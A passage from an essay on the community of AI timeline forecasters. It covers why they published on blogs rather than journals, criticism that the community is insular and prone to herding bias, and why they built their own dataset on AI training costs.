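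The specialists asked much vaguer questions about a more distant future. The agenda argues that AI timelines are probably less valuable because they predict abstract, poorly defined things. An academic who wanted to publish on the subject therefore had few suitable journals, and reviewers might not take the question seriously.

Journals are also slow. AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016, and the journal version came out in 2018. A donor deciding on this year's grants, or a reader choosing a career, would rather read a blog post now than wait for a journal article. The specialists could publish on blogs because their funders didn't judge them by journal articles, whereas a young academic who did the same would have had little to show a hiring committee.

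Outsiders often find the specialists' work insular. Gruetzemacher and colleagues made a mild version of this criticism, writing that nobody had published an objective overview of the field. When effective altruists argued in 2026 about whether to keep funding forecasting, a futurologist complained that they gave little or no support to foresight, an older practice dating from the 1960s. These criticisms reflect more than professional rivalry. Farmer and Lafond warn that shared information, herding and vested interests can bias expert opinion. People who read the same blogs and depend on the same funder are especially exposed to bias from shared information and herding.

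Karnofsky conceded the insularity but didn't want to wait for a mature field. In their defence, the specialists publish their data and invite criticism. This has sometimes worked better than peer review, which missed Armstrong and Sotala's mistake about experts. But a good reviewer might have found the errors in the *AI 2027* timelines model before a large audience read the scenario.

Academic technology forecasters had cost data on transistors, beer and dozens of chemicals, but not on the training of AI models, where spending and efficiency were changing faster than for almost anything they tracked. Specialists in AI forecasting had to build a dataset on AI training themselves.
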